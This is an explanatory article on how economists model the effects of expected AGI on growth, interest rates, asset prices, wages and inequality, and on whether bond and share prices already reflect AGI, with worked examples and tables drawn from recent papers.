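# Economic and market responses to expected AGI: what economists expect it to change and whether prices already reflect it

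## What would count as AGI, and how can a price reflect it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, at their level or better. Several companies are trying to build it, and a few of their leaders think they already have. AGI could raise output, replace workers, and make some firms very rich and others worthless, and economists have begun to estimate how much of each to expect. It could also affect what investors earn from a thirty-year loan to the US government or a share in a chip maker, so bond and share prices may reflect some of what investors believe about AGI.

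### AGI and transformative AI

Definitions of AGI differ. In 2018 OpenAI defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult, measured with human psychological tests adapted to ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. On that scale GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, scored 27%, and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57%. Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer to define several levels. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises them, a "competent" system matches the median skilled adult across most tasks, an "expert" system matches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" system matches the 99th.

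The ladder separates breadth from level of ability, which ordinary usage runs together. As Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Musser was responding to the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. Neither man named a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which adds that no generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of automation tasks. The consultancy Forrester did use written criteria, dating from August 2025,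 in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. It judged that Astra met the first of four stages, which requires only effective work within one domain under close supervision.

A system can meet a definition of this sort without changing the economy. The 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* describes a hypothetical system designed like OpenAI's o3, which could search the web and run code while it reasoned. This system always finds the right page and can download any program it needs, so it could beat anyone at chess by downloading a chess engine. It would outperform people across enough tasks that it would plausibly count as AGI under several definitions. Yet hospitals and freight companies would work no differently on the day its maker announced it as AGI. People would still have to build products around the system, train staff to use them, reorganise the work and change the rules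 that stand in the way. The essay predicts that this will take decades. That forecast is contested, but the example supports the weaker claim that ability comes first and economic change later, if at all.

OpenAI avoids the problem by making the economic result part of its definition, but one could apply that definition only after the result had occurred. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether people allow it to run experiments on patients, so no laboratory test could show whether a system qualifies.

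Economists mostly avoid this problem by using a second term, transformative AI, which means AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival, whatever its design. Holden Karnofsky, whose definition the *ETAI White Paper* (2024) adopts as a starting point, compared the effect to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Others set numerical thresholds, which vary widely. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) require total factor productivity to grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, the economist Basil Halperin has in mind world output growing by something like 30% a year, ten times the recent pace. An investor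 could confidently expect AI to meet the productivity threshold and still give 30% growth almost no chance.

### Growth, productivity and who gets the income

Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. Output that grows at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 30 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.8 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 2.1 |
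| 5% | 14 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 17 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 2,620 |

The first two rows are close to what cautious forecasts imply. In the modest scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that even 5% growth would be astounding, since the boom of the late 1990s took the United States only to about 4%. The last row has no precedent. Annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged under 3%, and that period was remarkable because the growth lasted for decades.

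Output can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour, which is called labour productivity. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) pairs this measure with total factor productivity, which counts capital as well as labour among the inputs. Suppose a delivery firm adds 25% to its fleet of vans and delivers 20% more parcels with the same drivers working the same hours. Its labour productivity has risen by 20%. If capital earns 40% of the firm's income, an economist would attribute about 10 percentage points of that rise to the extra vans (40% of 25) and the other 10 to total factor productivity, meaning better use of what the firm has. The distinction matters for AI because companies are spending heavily on chips and data centres, so some of any rise in output per hour will come from having more machines.

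US labour productivity rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), compared with an annual average of 2.2% since 1947. The bureau's first estimate for the same period, published in November as *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower. That revision is not much smaller than the whole effect of AI in the modest scenario.

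Output can rise without pay rising, so a growth forecast alone doesn't show whether workers would gain. The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. The rest goes, broadly, to the owners of capital as profit, interest and rent. In the third quarter of 2026 the US labour share was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If AI doubled output and halved that share, workers as a group would receive the same amount as before, and the owners of capital would receive about three times as much.

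### Why a price depends on two things

A share or a bond is a claim on future payments, and a dollar that arrives later is worth less than a dollar now, because the holder of today's dollar can lend it out and earn interest. The present value of a payment is what it is worth today. For a payment *X* due in *t* years, at a discount rate *r*, it is *X* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. Raising the discount rate from 2% to 5% cuts the present value of $100 due in thirty years from $55 to $23.

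AGI could affect a price in two ways, by changing expected payments and by changing the discount rate, and these effects can work against each other. If investors come to expect a payment of $200 instead of $100 in 30 years, while the discount rate rises from 2% to 5%, the claim's value falls from about $55 to $46. The expected payment would have to rise to about $239 to keep the price unchanged. Changes in the discount rate affect shares strongly because much of their value comes from payments far in the future. Halperin puts the average wait for a share's payments, weighted by their value, at ten or twenty years.

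AGI could raise or lower expected payments, since a firm that sells AI may earn far more and a firm whose product AI replaces may earn nothing. Its effect on the discount rate is contested and may differ between assets, so a claim about it needs to specify the asset. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, as do people who expect AI to kill them, and when savings are scarce borrowers must pay higher interest. Halperin regards this rise in interest rates as the least ambiguous of the market effects. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) disputes that view with a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. In the same model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares climbs from 6% to over 20%, so the discount rate falls for a safe bond and rises for a share.

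### Bond yields and real yields

A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price. The buyer finds it by reversing the present-value calculation, using the price and the promised payment to solve for the rate. An investor who pays $55 for the promise of $100 in thirty years earns 2% a year. If the price of that promise drops to $23, a new buyer earns 5%. Price and yield must move in opposite directions because the promised payment stays fixed. According to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), the yield on the thirty-year US Treasury bond fell by 0.006 percentage points to 5.295% on 23 November 2026, as its price rose by 3/32 of a dollar per $100 of face value to a little over $101. Traders would call this a fall of 0.6 basis points, where a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point.

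Part of an ordinary bond's yield compensates for inflation, and the rest is the real yield. Investors can observe the real yield directly because the US Treasury also sells inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. In early December 2026, the ten-year yield was 5.07% on ordinary Treasury bonds and 2.91% on TIPS, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The gap of about 2.2 points is roughly the inflation investors expect, plus a premium for the risk that they are wrong.

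Studies of AGI and interest rates use real yields because the theory concerns how many goods people will be able to buy and predicts little about the price level. In *Is It Real?*, Chinn (2026) found that most of the rise in the ten-year yield between late February and late September was a rise in real yields, as measured by TIPS. That rules out inflation as the main cause but leaves many other possibilities, such as central-bank policy and heavy borrowing by companies building data centres.

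### What "priced in" means

An investor who owns the thirty-year promise at $55 and becomes convinced that AGI will soon raise real interest rates by three percentage points will want to sell before the price drops to $23. If enough people with enough money share her conviction, their selling pushes the price down now, years before any AGI exists. The efficient market hypothesis is the general claim that prices already reflect the information available to investors, because anyone who spots a mispriced asset can profit by trading until the price adjusts. An event is priced in when today's price already reflects it, so its arrival would not by itself move the price.

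A price can partly reflect an event before it happens. Suppose a share would be worth $200 if a laboratory succeeds and $100 if it fails. Ignoring discounting and risk aversion, investors who think success has a 25% chance will pay $125, and news of success will then raise the price by 60%. Investors who are 90% sure of success will pay $190, and the same news will raise the price by about 5%. A small reaction to a large event may therefore mean that investors expected it or that they thought it mattered little to that firm. An observer cannot tell which from the size of the move.

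Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, applied the efficient market hypothesis to the bond market. Thirty- to fifty-year real interest rates were low at the time, and they saw two possible explanations. Either transformative AI was unlikely within that period, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Halperin acknowledges that people in the AI industry have in effect bet their careers and tens of billions of dollars on the second explanation, but he gives considerable weight to the market's record. Both explanations, however, assume that AGI would raise rates. If the model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* is closer to correct, low rates are compatible with well-informed investors who expect AGI soon. Tests of market prices have long had this problem, because they need a theory of what the right price would be, and a mismatch may mean that the theory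 is wrong.

### Arrival, spread and capture

Discussions of whether markets "believe in AGI" usually mix three questions: when AGI will arrive, how fast its effects will spread through the economy, and who will receive the gains. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, a survey of sixteen conference papers, give reasons to expect the answers to differ. Ben Jones finds that the need for physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would delay the effects of even unlimited machine intelligence. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton find that a country importing AI from a monopolist could lose jobs, pay high prices and end up worse off even though its productivity had risen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the effect of AGI on wages and employment as an open question because it depends on adoption, regulation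 and how quickly capabilities advance.

A share price combines all three answers in one number. For example, two investors might both believe that AGI, once fully in use, would add $1,000 billion a year to output, and value an AI company by the profit they expect it to make from this in 2040. The first gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving in time, expects a quarter of the effect to have spread by then, and thinks competition will leave the company a tenth of the gains, so she expects a profit of $20 billion. The second gives AGI only a 10% chance, but thinks that if it arrives, half of the effect will have spread and the company will keep 40% of the gains, so he also expects $20 billion. At the same discount rate, they will pay the same price for the share, even though the first investor thinks AGI is eight times as likely as the second does.

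Government bonds largely avoid the third question, because the lender's return does not depend on which company wins. But their yields do not separate the first two, when AGI arrives and how fast it spreads. An investor who expects AGI in 2030 and a slow spread could expect similar average growth over the next thirty years to one who expects it in 2045 and a fast spread, and both could accept the same thirty-year yield.

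## How much would AGI raise economic growth?

Economists' estimates of what AI will add to annual growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points to more than 20. The lowest come from adding up the savings on tasks that AI already helps with. The highest come from models in which machines do all the work, including building and improving machines. Estimates in between come from models in which AI does many tasks at almost no cost, but output is limited by how fast people do the rest. Some economists have published more than one of these estimates, and most of the difference between them comes from what each model assumes AI can do.

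### Adding up the savings

If a task accounts for 2% of an economy's spending and its cost falls by 10%, the economy can make everything it made before with 0.2% less labour and capital. Under Hulten's theorem, total factor productivity rises by roughly the sum of such savings across all tasks.

The best-known low estimate, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), applies this rule to the AI of its time. About a fifth of tasks in the US economy were exposed to AI on the measure he used. He expected firms to find it profitable to automate a little under a quarter of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of the labour cost of such tasks. Since labour is only part of their cost, the saving on total cost was 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives

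0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07 points a year.

Acemoglu was not modelling AGI, and both of his inputs describe the chatbots of about 2023. Other economists soon changed them. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices in the same year and arrived at 0.7 points a year, ten times as much, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Korinek and colleagues redid the exercise with figures from 2026. They split the share of tasks in two: the tasks AI can affect, and the fraction of occasions on which people actually use it for them. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30% of work tasks, people use it on 40% of occasions, and it cuts the cost each time by 36%, or 0.45 in the logarithms that the formula needs. Labour earns 60% of income, so the productivity gain is

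0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032,

or about 3%.

| Scenario for 2030 | Work tasks AI can affect | Occasions on which people use it | Cost cut each time | GDP compared with no AI | Growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | – | 2.0% |
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | +1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | +8.3% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | +32.4% | 15.4% |

The modest inputs yield a productivity gain of about 0.7%, almost exactly Acemoglu's figure, but over six years instead of ten. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms need more machines to do work that people used to do, as with the delivery firm's extra vans. In the substantial scenario, productivity accounts for about 3 points of the 8.3 and additional capital for most of the rest. In the extreme scenario, growth is 15.4% in the last year but averages about 7% from 2024 to 2030.

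All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 estimate that AI can affect 14% of work tasks and that people use it on those tasks a tenth of the time. That puts AI in 1.4% of the economy's work, compared with Acemoglu's figure of 4.6% for a whole decade. The 2030 values are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues give them no probabilities. Hulten's theorem is also exact only for small changes. If AI makes a large amount of work nearly free, the share of spending on that work changes too, and the effect on growth depends on what people do with the savings.

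### Tasks that AI does not speed up

A bottleneck task is one that production needs but AI does not speed up, so it limits total output. Charles Jones, who has done the most to develop this idea for AI, calls such tasks weak links. The weak-link idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

How much a bottleneck limits growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use σ% more of it relative to the other. If σ is below one, relative use of the cheaper task rises by a smaller percentage than its relative price falls, so its share of spending shrinks.

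Take an economy with two equally important halves and an elasticity of 0.5. AI does the tasks in one half, in quantity *A*, and people do those in the other, in quantity *H*. Total output is then

*Y* = 2 / (1/*A* + 1/*H*).

When both quantities are 1, output is 1. If AI doubles its half, output rises to 1.33. A tenfold increase brings it to 1.82 and a hundredfold increase to 1.98. Even if AI makes its half unlimited, output only doubles, because 1/*A* cannot fall below zero and the human half has not changed.

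Under Jones and Tonetti's general rule, if AI can do an unlimited amount of the tasks that make up a share *s* of costs, output rises by a factor of (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of costs that AI makes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
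| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

So free and unlimited software would make the United States about 2% richer at an elasticity of 0.5. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones has also calculated that AI could raise GDP by 19% by taking over all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all economic inputs. This is the table's result for an elasticity of 0.2.

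These gains look small partly because the formula assumes the human half keeps the same workers as before. Suppose instead that labour is the only input in the two-halves economy and that everyone whose work AI takes over can move to the human tasks. *H* then doubles as well, and output rises fourfold. The true figure would be lower, because many displaced accountants won't become electricians, but the formula still understates what a flexible workforce could do. Even a doubling of output, spread over thirty years, would add about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth, roughly doubling the usual US rate until the gain ran out.

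Such large differences rest on weak estimates of the elasticity. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which traces back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates range from below one to above it. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. A value below one is more plausible, because an elasticity of one or more would imply that an infinite supply of a single task, such as making spreadsheets, makes total output infinite. But people can redesign work to avoid a bottleneck. E-mail, for example, let people send messages without relying on postal workers, and Jones and Tonetti treat such inventions as new procedures for an old task.

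History gives the bottleneck view some support. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. Electricity, engines and antibiotics did not change that rate either. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks. He also allows for a more pessimistic reading, in which growth would have fallen below 2% without the great inventions and AI is just the next of them.

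### What happens as the bottlenecks disappear

The set of tasks that AI can do is fixed in the two-halves example, but it grows in a longer-run model by Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Charles Jones (2019). In that model, bottlenecks may hold growth down for a long time, but growth can still explode if AI comes to do every task in producing both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti tried to estimate the timing of this process. They first measured how much past growth came from automation, and found that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth that followed. Machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, so the gain came from shifting more tasks from people to machines. The main weakness is the data on which tasks firms automated in which year, which Jones and Tonetti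 got by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' lead in annual improvement in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

They then ran the model forward, with automation speeding up research and research speeding up automation. If machines improve at the historical pace of private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In that case, the paths look the same for about 75 years whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or none. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Economists call this a singularity, the point where a model stops being usable.)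 Jones showed higher numbers for the fast case in May 2026, with growth reaching 13%.

The fast case begins with growth of 4.2%, about the rate of the late-1990s boom, so it starts above the current rate. If people keep some tasks permanently, growth eventually falls to the rate at which they get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. An almost fully automated economy could therefore be very rich but grow more slowly than today's.

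Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts most of this model but disputes its inputs. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks robots will match a typical person at general labour by about 2030. The remaining bottlenecks would then be things such as energy supply, which machines can help expand, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter. He adds that the historical data in the Jones and Tonetti paper end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show how general-purpose AI affects the trend. His argument is sound if machines can do every task, because human labour then no longer limits growth in the model. But his date for the robots is a forecast, and most of the disagreement about growth depends on that date.

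Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia challenge the argument that bottlenecks will limit growth. In their model, people working on a bottleneck task produce data about how to do it, and AI firms use the data to automate it. Stronger bottlenecks draw more people into these tasks, which generates more data for automating them and makes a singularity possible in the long run. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* points out that this result depends on the optimistic assumption that more data can reduce an AI system's errors to zero. It adds that start-ups now exist to supply high-quality data, which suggests that not every worker produces the kind the model relies on.

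### When output buys more workers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth explosive when it reaches ten times the usual rate in today's leading economies, roughly the 30% a year that Halperin has in mind. The case for expecting such growth is that AGI could remove the limit that labour places on it. A country that doubles its output can buy twice as many machines but not twice as many workers, so each additional machine has fewer workers to go with it and adds less than the last. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, describes labour as the bottleneck of the industrial age and argues that AGI with robots would make it reproducible, like any other kind of capital.

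If machines can do everything, output is simply proportional to the stock of machines, *Y* = *aK*, where *a* is what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year. Let the economy invest a share *i* of its output, and let machines lose a fraction *d* of their value each year. The growth rate is then

*g* = *ia* − *d*.

Full automation would remove the shortage of workers, and growth would then depend on how cheap and durable the machine workers are and how much of its income society invests. The United States now produces about 40 cents of output a year per dollar of capital. If fully automatic machines did no better, and the economy invested 20% of output and lost 5% of its machines a year, growth would be 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3%. If a dollar of machines produced a dollar of output a year, growth would be 15%. Raising investment to 35% as well would bring growth to 30%. But chips become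 obsolete faster than buildings do, and if machines lost 20% of their value a year, growth would fall back to 15% even with the higher investment.

Trammell and Korinek's review of the literature finds that in a wide range of models, fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own. Wages could rise or fall.

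Research matters because it can raise *a*, but ideas get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that once an economy has doubled its productivity, it needs about 8.6 times as much research effort to keep productivity growing at the same rate. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If software research were as hard as research in the economy on average, it would then need 8.6 times the effort to keep pace, so progress would slow to less than a quarter of its earlier rate and keep slowing. If it needed only 1.7 times the effort, progress would speed up by nearly a fifth with every doubling of efficiency.

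The software loop accelerates only if doubling software quality less than doubles the effort needed for the next step. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains how researchers use past data to estimate whether this condition holds. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the resources used to improve them, returns were strong enough for the loop to accelerate.

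*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two more feedback loops: progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other research leads to a singularity within six years.

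That result seems to conflict with the scenarios in the first table, where even in the most extreme case AI's effect on research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers, but their assumptions differ. In the scenario paper, research receives the same share of GDP with AI as without it, physical tasks slow it down, and new ideas do not speed up automation. Korinek and colleagues therefore call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. The six-year figure assumes that software research is fully automated from the start and is not a forecast of when that will happen. Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the paper containing that figure, told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that a boom like the late 1990s, with no 30% growth in the next five years, was entirely plausible.

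*GATE* (2025), a model built by the research organisation Epoch AI, simulates the feedback between AI investment and economic output. Investment pays for chips and better algorithms, which the model combines into a single quantity, effective compute. More effective compute widens the range of tasks that AI can do and increases the number of digital workers available for each. Those workers raise output, and part of the additional output is reinvested in AI. The model allows for bottlenecks, limits on energy, a fixed stock of land or natural resources, and the cost of building factories and data centres quickly. Users choose the settings, and the model projects the resulting growth.

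The standard version of *GATE* has an all-knowing planner who chooses investment to maximise the value of consumption over time. An optional setting makes investors unsure how much compute automation will need, which could lead them to invest less and slow the process. The model leaves out the supply of training data, new kinds of task and productivity growth unrelated to AI. Some of these omissions raise its growth projections and others lower them, so it is more useful for seeing which settings matter than for a central estimate.

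### Objections to explosive growth

The planet's energy, land and minerals are finite, so growth must eventually stop. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that people who raise this objection rarely calculate how large the economy could get first. At 30% a year, output grows tenfold in about nine years and a hundredfold in under eighteen, so even a limit at ten times today's output would allow most of a decade of explosive growth. The objection is stronger when applied to the speed of growth. Power stations and mines take years to build, and a shortage of either could keep growth well below 30% long before output neared any final limit.

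The difficulty of finding ideas threatens the research loop more directly, because more AI researchers may not produce proportionally more research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) observes that the usual model implies some number of first-year computing students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers. Because that is implausible, the paper separates efficiency, the research AI produces per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Running more copies of an AI helps only with the tasks it can already do. Shortages of computing power for experiments and of training data could also slow the loop, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

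Davidson and colleagues answer that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. AI companies already report that their models speed up internal research, which shows that some version of the loop operates, but not whether the returns are high enough for it to accelerate.

Regulation could preserve bottlenecks that technology would otherwise remove. If the law required people to do tasks that make up 5% of costs, the gain would be capped at a factor of 20 with an elasticity of 0.5, or 3.6 with an elasticity of 0.3 (last row of the bottleneck table). Korinek counts legal barriers among the temporary obstacles to automation. They may be temporary because a large country that allowed AI into nearly all work, and grew at 30% while its rivals grew at 3%, would soon have an economy several times theirs, which would put pressure on them to follow. But voters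 and professions can defend costly rules for decades. Even with a cap of 3.6, the economy could grow at 30% a year for almost five years.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. They warn against placing much confidence in that estimate because it relies on economic models applied far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

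### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The biggest reason the estimates differ is the share of tasks they assume AI will take over. Acemoglu assumed 4.6% within ten years, the extreme scenario assumes 30% by 2030, and the models that predict explosive growth require AI to take over nearly all tasks.

Substitutability matters most in the middle of that range. If AI makes 2% of costs free, output rises by 0.5% when the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks is 0.2, and by 6% when it is 0.75. If AI makes half of costs free, output rises by 19% at the lower elasticity and eightfold at the higher one. Once AI and robots can do everything, this elasticity no longer limits output.

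Automating research mainly affects how soon growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti model research as being automated gradually along with the rest of the economy, and even in their fast case growth doesn't explode until almost 2060. Davidson and colleagues start with software research fully automated, and growth explodes in six years.

Robots deserve as much attention as any of these, because AGI usually refers only to intellectual work. Cognitive occupations employ about 62% of US workers, and labour earns about 60% of income, so if pay were equal across occupations, cognitive work would account for roughly 37% of costs. By the bottleneck formula, making all of that work free would raise output by 12% if the elasticity is 0.2 and by 60% if it is 0.5. Spread over twenty years, that is 0.6 to 2.4 additional percentage points of growth a year, before counting faster research or the output of workers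 who move to other jobs. For growth to reach 30% a year, AI would also have to take over most physical work, or improve research enough to build machines that could.

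## What would AGI do to wages and the distribution of income?

In the standard models of automation, labour's share of income falls towards zero once machines can do nearly everything, as the economist Philip Trammell notes in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Wages could still be good if total output grew enough. Economists disagree about what would happen to wages, and about whether people would keep paying for human work that machines could do.

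### When wages rise and when they collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. The people who did those tasks move into the remaining ones, which lowers wages. But machines also become more useful, so investors build more of them, which raises the value of the work only people can do. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is faster.

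The table applies their formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. It assumes that one machine does as much as one worker at any task the machine can do. A wage of 1 is what people would earn with no machines.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 10 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 30 |
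| 99% or more | 1 | 1 |

With ten machines per worker, pay is highest when machines can do about 70% of tasks. At 90%, pay is three-quarters below that peak, because so many workers share the remaining tenth of tasks that an extra worker is worth little more than an extra machine. Having ten times as many machines delays this fall but does not prevent it.

If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save and invest, but if some tasks always remain for people, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds. With Korinek and Suh's settings, the stock of machines can grow by 18% a year in the long run. When the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by 2% a year, roughly the historical pace in rich countries. Faster automation raises wage growth up to a point, and when the share shrinks by 9% a year, wages grow by 18%. Beyond that, investors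 can't build machines fast enough to keep human work scarce. When the share shrinks by 15% a year, wages grow by only 6%, and above 18% they collapse.

Two of their simulations use an estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five, wages collapse after about three. In both cases output eventually grows by 18% a year, while a worker earns almost two-thirds less than at the start. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse too, but start to recover around the ninth year, once investors have built enough machines to make human labour scarce again.

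These results change if the supply of some inputs is fixed or if machines also do research. If fixed inputs such as land and minerals earn a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even at the slow 1% pace of automation, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine. Automated research pushes wages up, because better technology makes both workers and machines more productive, so pay can rise again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely to matter but do not combine them in one model.

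### How computing costs limit pay

No employer would pay a person more than it costs to have a computer do the same work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what this limit on wages implies. He assumes that AGI can do any work, including physical work, with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing.

Suppose a basket of goods takes an hour of work to produce and nothing else, so it costs $40 when people earn $40 an hour. At first, the computing needed to do an hour's work costs $200, and nobody uses it. Once that computing costs less than $40, its cost is the most an employer will pay a person for the hour, but it is also the price of the basket. The hours of machine work in the table are illustrative.

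| Computing cost of an hour's work | Hourly wage | Price of the basket | Baskets an hour's pay buys | Machine hours per human hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $40 | $40 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| $10 | $10 | $10 | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| $1 | $1 | $1 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |

The worker can still buy exactly what she could before. Labour's share falls to a thousandth because the economy makes a thousand times as many baskets and the owners of computing receive the rest. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers in 2023 together matched only 1,000 to 100,000 human brains in operations per second, so computing has much room to grow.

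In his full model, total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level, and they may rise. In the proof, a few workers move to a zone without AGI and produce as they did before. If they could produce more there than they add to output outside, a competitive economy would already have moved them.

This guarantee holds only if labour and computing are the only scarce inputs, as Restrepo acknowledges. If the worker in the example used to spend $12 of each hour's pay on rent, and rent stays at $12 because data centres and solar farms compete for the land, a wage of $10 would not cover it. The guarantee also applies only to workers as a group. Someone with a scarce skill loses the extra pay it earned her once AI can do the last of her tasks. Her pay adjusts gradually if a shortage of computing delays automation, but if computing is plentiful and the delay comes from algorithms, it drops as soon as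 someone finds the right algorithm.

The two-thirds pay cut in Korinek and Suh's simulations is compatible with Restrepo's guarantee because the two models have different starting points. Korinek and Suh's workers begin with 4.6 units of machinery each, which raises their pay until the machinery can work without them. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing and no other capital. People who own their tools could carry on as before, but those who use someone else's would have to outbid AI for them. Whether a household loses from AGI therefore depends partly on how much capital it owns.

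### If income comes from owning capital

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that inequality would grow without limit if robots could replace workers. They build on Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which held that wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. They argue that robots able to use the hammers themselves would remove this check on inequality.

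Differences in saving would then compound. Suppose two equally wealthy families both earn 20% a year on their capital. If one saves 90% of that income and the other saves half, their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year. The first family is eight times as rich as the second after thirty years, and 67 times as rich after sixty. A family with no capital would have only its wages to save from.

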